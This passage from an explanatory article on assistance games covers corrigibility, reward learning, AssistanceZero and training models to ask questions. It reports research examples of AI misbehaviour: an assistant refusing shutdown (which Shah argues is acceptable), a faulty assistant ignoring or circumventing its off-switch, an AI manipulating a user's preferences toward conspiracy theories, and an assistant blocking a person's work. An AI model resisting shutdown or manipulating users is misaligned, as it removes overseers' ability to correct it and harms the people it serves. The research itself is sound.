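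Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has called the uncertainty a "red herring". He argues that specifying an update rule that leads to a good goal is just another way of specifying a good goal, and that all the difficulty lies in the rule. Responding to a similar complaint, Russell told Alexander that nobody can write down the square root of a trillion-digit number from memory, but a programmer can write a method for finding it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But no rule of this kind has been proven to work, so Russell's example shows only that Ngo goes too far in calling the rule "just" another way of specifying the goal.

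Shah accepts that a fully informed assistant might refuse to shut down, and doesn't consider this a flaw. He compares it to parents who care about their toddler but don't kill themselves when the toddler, in a tantrum, wishes them dead. Shah also expects a well-specified assistant to be very patient about learning. With billions of years ahead of it, it could spend a thousand of them learning one fact about θ if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of the outcome. Shah worries that the safety margin may be narrow, because a slightly wrong model of the human could lead to a slightly wrong reward function and still end in catastrophe. But he doubts that a small error would produce an assistant that approves of murder, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

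*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) names the two standards in this dispute. A *shutdown-aligned* system shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person. A *shutdown-instructable* system obeys a shutdown order, ensures that the person will give one when needed, and can always stop without doing harm. Shah's toddler argument supports the first standard, while Yudkowsky wants something closer to the second. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that the desirable behavior depends on the circumstances, so it could accommodate Shah's example, but a designer would still need to specify which refusals are acceptable.

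Two-phase reward learning also faces the problem of fully updated deference, since the system it produces has nothing to gain from a person's veto even when first deployed. It does let engineers inspect the learned reward function before any system acts on it. Designers could do much the same with an assistant by having it learn under supervision, examining its beliefs, and then deploying it with its remaining uncertainty intact.

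### When the reward function contains a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of an error that learning can't fix. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One time in ten, a programming mistake flips the sign of the θ term, and the assistant scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ. That score is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the assistant prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ.

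When θ is 1, the person actually loses 50 from the risky action. The mistake and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The best possible outcome is 2, so the person expects a net loss no matter what instructions they give. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty assistant expects to do better by ignoring it. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply, since it assumes the assistant's beliefs about what the person wants are correct.

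Carey compared this with an assistant whose code forces it to obey the button. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant does something else. This yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. The protection fails again if the faulty assistant can find a way around the button. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified component, because people need it most when the rest of the system has gone wrong.

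Later work has tried to build in deference without depending on the assistant remaining uncertain about θ. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires an AI that already tries to maximize a person's utility, and that building one is an open problem. It proposes a method that can modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) obtains corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction, from a small set of separate utility functions.

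A mistake in the human model can do similar damage. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models people who are still finding out what they like. Someone might try an unfamiliar restaurant just to see whether it is good, and a robot that assumes they already know would infer the wrong preference. Two-phase reward learning is open to this error because it also has to interpret human behavior, and to Carey's because it can also contain a flipped sign. Its engineers may catch the mistake during inspection. If they don't, the system can't correct even the errors that an assistant could recover from, because it has stopped learning.

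### People whose preferences change

The standard assistance game keeps θ fixed, but people change their minds, and an AI system can help change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so converting him increases its total over three or more steps.

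Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that two-phase reward learning may do this, and that it can lock those preferences in. If the system learned its reward function while Bob believed in conspiracies, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he lost interest. Retraining it periodically might not help, because by then Bob might ask for more conspiracy theories.

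An assistant that assumes a fixed θ at least keeps learning, but it misreads a change of mind as more evidence about a fixed preference. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether someone prefers salad or fast food, and assumes people choose what they prefer 80% of the time. If the person picks salad 20 times, they must then pick fast food 20 times before the assistant is back to even odds.

Letting θ change makes the assistant more responsive, but it can bring back the problem that Armstrong and colleagues identified. If the assistant's actions can change θ and its reward depends on the new value, it has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by letting preferences vary from round to round but fixing the whole sequence before the game begins. Their assistant can follow a person's changing preferences, but the model leaves out any influence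 the assistant might have on those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and each either permitted undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. One of their own proposals allows only policies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except inaction.

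## Whether assistants can be built this way

The 2020 paper describes optimal assistants but leaves open how to build one. As Shah explained on TalkRL, an exact solution is intractable because the assistant must keep a probability for every reward function the person might have and update all of them whenever the person acts. The assistant needs only three probabilities if the person could want any of three pie fillings, but a person with 100 independent yes-or-no preferences could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions, or about 10³⁰.

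Planning adds more computation, because the assistant has to consider how its belief would change after everything that might happen. If it and the person have ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions over ten steps. Rewriting the game as an assistance POMDP doesn't remove this difficulty, since POMDPs are hard to solve for the same reason. Earlier experiments had therefore used fewer than 20 possible goals, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, in small grid worlds where the goal might be to collect lemons or gemstones.

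Shah said that plenty of work remained on algorithms for the paper's mathematics. He didn't plan to do it himself because he thought it would matter less than persuading people to build systems that reason like assistants.

### Training a system to reason like an assistant

Training with RLHF could in principle produce an assistant in Shah's sense. But Shah has explained why nobody can count on this, and he gives that unreliability as his main reason for not working on assistance games.

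Deep learning searches a huge space of programs for one that scores well in training. To get the safety benefits of assistance, the program it finds would have to stay uncertain about what people want and narrow that uncertainty by observing them. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs would do the same things there, including some that don't reason like an assistant.

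A chatbot that asks "Which one?" whenever a request could refer to two files may be weighing how useful the answer would be, or it may have learned that a question follows requests like this. Chatbots of both kinds would behave identically until the user went offline with a deadline approaching. The first kind would then make its best guess, while the second would ask and wait.

Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers write the reasoning. He still finds them useful for thinking about how a deployed system should behave, but he is less sure what they imply for training, when there is usually no person to assist.

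One response is to program the reasoning explicitly and use a trained model for its inputs. In REVOIR, the question-selection method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, an ordinary program compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and engineers can inspect that comparison. But a language model supplies all the inputs, including the guesses about what the user means and the estimated rewards, so engineers still have to trust a learned program for those.

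### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance on a much larger problem, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and only the person can see the blueprint, which corresponds to θ. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

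The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. PPO easily learned to build a house when given the blueprint, but without it the assistant contributed nothing. If a guess about a block is right 30% of the time, placing the block is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so early in training the assistant learns to leave blocks alone. Being able to predict the house would help, but prediction alone earns no reward.

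Laidlaw and colleagues improved PPO somewhat by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct placements. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The algorithm AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn a reward, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both. To predict the blueprint, the network gives a probability for each of ten block types at each location. This takes 11,000 numbers, while an exact belief would need a probability for every possible house. The 11,000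 numbers are enough to calculate the expected reward because each block adds to the score separately.

During the search, AssistanceZero tries out an action for the assistant and draws a human action from its predictions. It adds both to the history h, which gives a longer imagined history h′, and predicts the blueprint again. The estimated reward is

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴬ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) · p̂(θ | h′), summed over θ

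where p̂ is the network's predicted probability.

AssistanceZero differs from two-phase reward learning, even though it has separate components for predicting the goal and choosing actions. A two-phase planner would use the same probabilities for θ throughout its search, while AssistanceZero revises them after every imagined human action. Its plans can therefore account for how the first row of a wall, once the person has laid it, will show which material to use for the rest. AssistanceZero also keeps learning during the actual game. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the share of the house built by the assistant fell from about 25% to zero.

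Training also required a model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games played by five people and compared eight models with them. Real people finished 42% of a house within five minutes. The two models that assumed nearly optimal play finished at least 96%, the best model that only imitated the recordings finished 17%, and a model that combined imitation with planning finished 44%. Assistants trained with the nearly optimal models did worst when paired with the other models, which shows how much misspecification can matter in practice.

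The table gives the results for houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
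| Imitation and planning | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with the search switched off after training. Running it this way takes less compute, but it raises Shah's concern again, because the network then chooses actions without any explicit planning that an engineer could check.

The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident. The fine-tuned version also learned to imitate an expert human helper, but from only nine recorded games, which may partly explain why it did so little. Neither was trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out because raters would have to compare single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, where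 it is hard to judge whether, for example, a step left is more helpful than a step up.

No baseline learned a reward function first and then built the house, so the experiment doesn't directly test the 2020 paper's comparison. It does show that an assistance game of this size can be solved well enough to be useful. The assistant can't ask questions in this game, so most of its advantage comes from learning while the person works.

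After a practice round, sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants particularly liked that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the other wrong ones itself.

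### Guarantees for simpler games

AssistanceZero's policy is not guaranteed to be close to optimal. Two papers from 2026 prove such guarantees for more restricted games.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of many short rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward. Unlike in the standard game, the assistant sees the reward. With N possible preferences, m human actions and k assistant actions, there are mᴺ · kᵐ pairs of policies. Ten preferences, three human actions and five assistant actions give more than 7 million pairs.

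Their algorithms avoid checking every pair by using a form of diminishing returns, in which each extra combination of a signal and a response adds less when the players already have many good ones. The person has to follow an algorithm too, and it changes policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. Performance is measured by regret:

Regret = (1 − 1/e) · (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward earned)

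The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Over T rounds, regret grows at most roughly as T^(3/4), so the regret per round shrinks toward zero. The players therefore eventually earn at least about 63% of the best possible average reward. If they agree on a code in advance, regret grows only as about √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

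People don't choose their actions by running such an algorithm. The pie example also needs several steps of work toward one fixed preference, a kind of long interaction that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave as an open problem.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* covers longer tasks, provided the person's first move can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side.

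A robot that assumes the person is thinking only about the blocks learns little from this. Someone who wanted A would always place the block there, and someone who wanted B would do so half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot prevent this mistake.

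The proposed robot assumes that the person anticipates its response. Someone who wanted B would put their block on top, because that rules out A and the robot would then put its own block at the side. If the person puts their block at the side, the robot therefore concludes that they want A and completes the right shape, whatever it initially believed.

The method is exact when every goal has its own signal and signaling doesn't reduce the reward. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. It needs at least as many human actions as goals, but the Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The proof also assumes a fully rational person, and the only test is the block example.

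### Teaching language models to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models with assistance games as well. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user and see the description, while the assistant would have to work it out from the conversation. Another model, also given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

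Because the reward depends on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also get no extra reward for fooling the user unless it fooled the judge too. A coding assistant could be scored on tests the user can't see, which would give it a reason to fix bugs the user hasn't noticed.

Researchers have already tried parts of this plan. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions before a writing task scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the same model before training. Fine-tuning it to imitate synthetic conversations lowered the score to 0.46. This suggests that copying the form of a helpful conversation doesn't teach a model which questions are worth asking.

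*SpeakRL* (2025) used 25,000 synthetic conversations and rewarded the timing and content of questions. The trained model had an 80% higher success rate than the original and needed shorter conversations, which fits the claim that a good assistant asks only what it needs to know. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a more detailed reward that scores each question by how well it brings out the missing fact, with a bonus at the end for good timing. But the designers decide in advance which fact is missing, whereas Shah's assistant would have to work out for itself what matters to its plans.

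Knowing when to ask also helps little if a model can't use the answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), trained models chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time, but gave the right final answer in only 34–39% of cases. On ambiguous questions where they correctly asked for clarification, their final answers were right only 20–29% of the time.

These experiments support the view that models ask better questions when training rewards the results of those questions. They provide less evidence for assistance over two-phase learning, because the models mostly ask before they start work, and a two-phase system could do that too. A stronger test would be a long task in which the user is away at first and some questions become relevant only later.

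Simulated users are another weakness. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that chatbots are unrealistically cooperative and orderly when they simulate users, because their developers trained them to be good assistants. The paper's alternative, a model trained to imitate users, matches real people's behavior more closely. An assistant trained with overly cooperative simulated users may learn to expect clear answers that real people don't give.

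### Helping without working out the goal

Questions also interrupt people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assistant can often help without asking about the user's goal or trying to infer it. The assistant in the paper instead tries to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A person whose four choices reliably lead to four different outcomes has two bits of empowerment, while a person whose choices all lead to the same outcome has none.

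Du, Tiomkin and colleagues proposed this kind of assistance in *AvE* (2020) for cases where there are too many possible goals to list or the list might leave out the right one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, the assistant's empowerment objective sets a lower bound on the reward the person can achieve. The proof assumes that every reward function is equally likely. Real preferences are much less varied, and an assistant that acted on this assumption would try as hard to keep a salt pie possible as an apple pie.

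Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to code completion. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation of a human-written program is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next ten words or symbols each have a probability of 0.95. Their combined probability is 0.60, so the assistant writes them. If the eleventh has a probability of 0.3, including it would lower the combined probability to 0.18, so the assistant stops and leaves that decision to the programmer.

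In a study with 18 programmers, the programmers preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of the accepted code.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game that uses empowerment in place of the unknown reward. In the pie example, such an assistant could make the crust and leave the filling to Alice. But it would have no basis for choosing between a pie and a plain cake, because that depends on how much she would enjoy each. The pretrained Minecraft assistant was similarly cautious. It acted only when it could confidently predict the builder's next action, and it built about 2% of the house. Programmers write a lot of predictable code, so the same caution is probably much less of a drawback for them.
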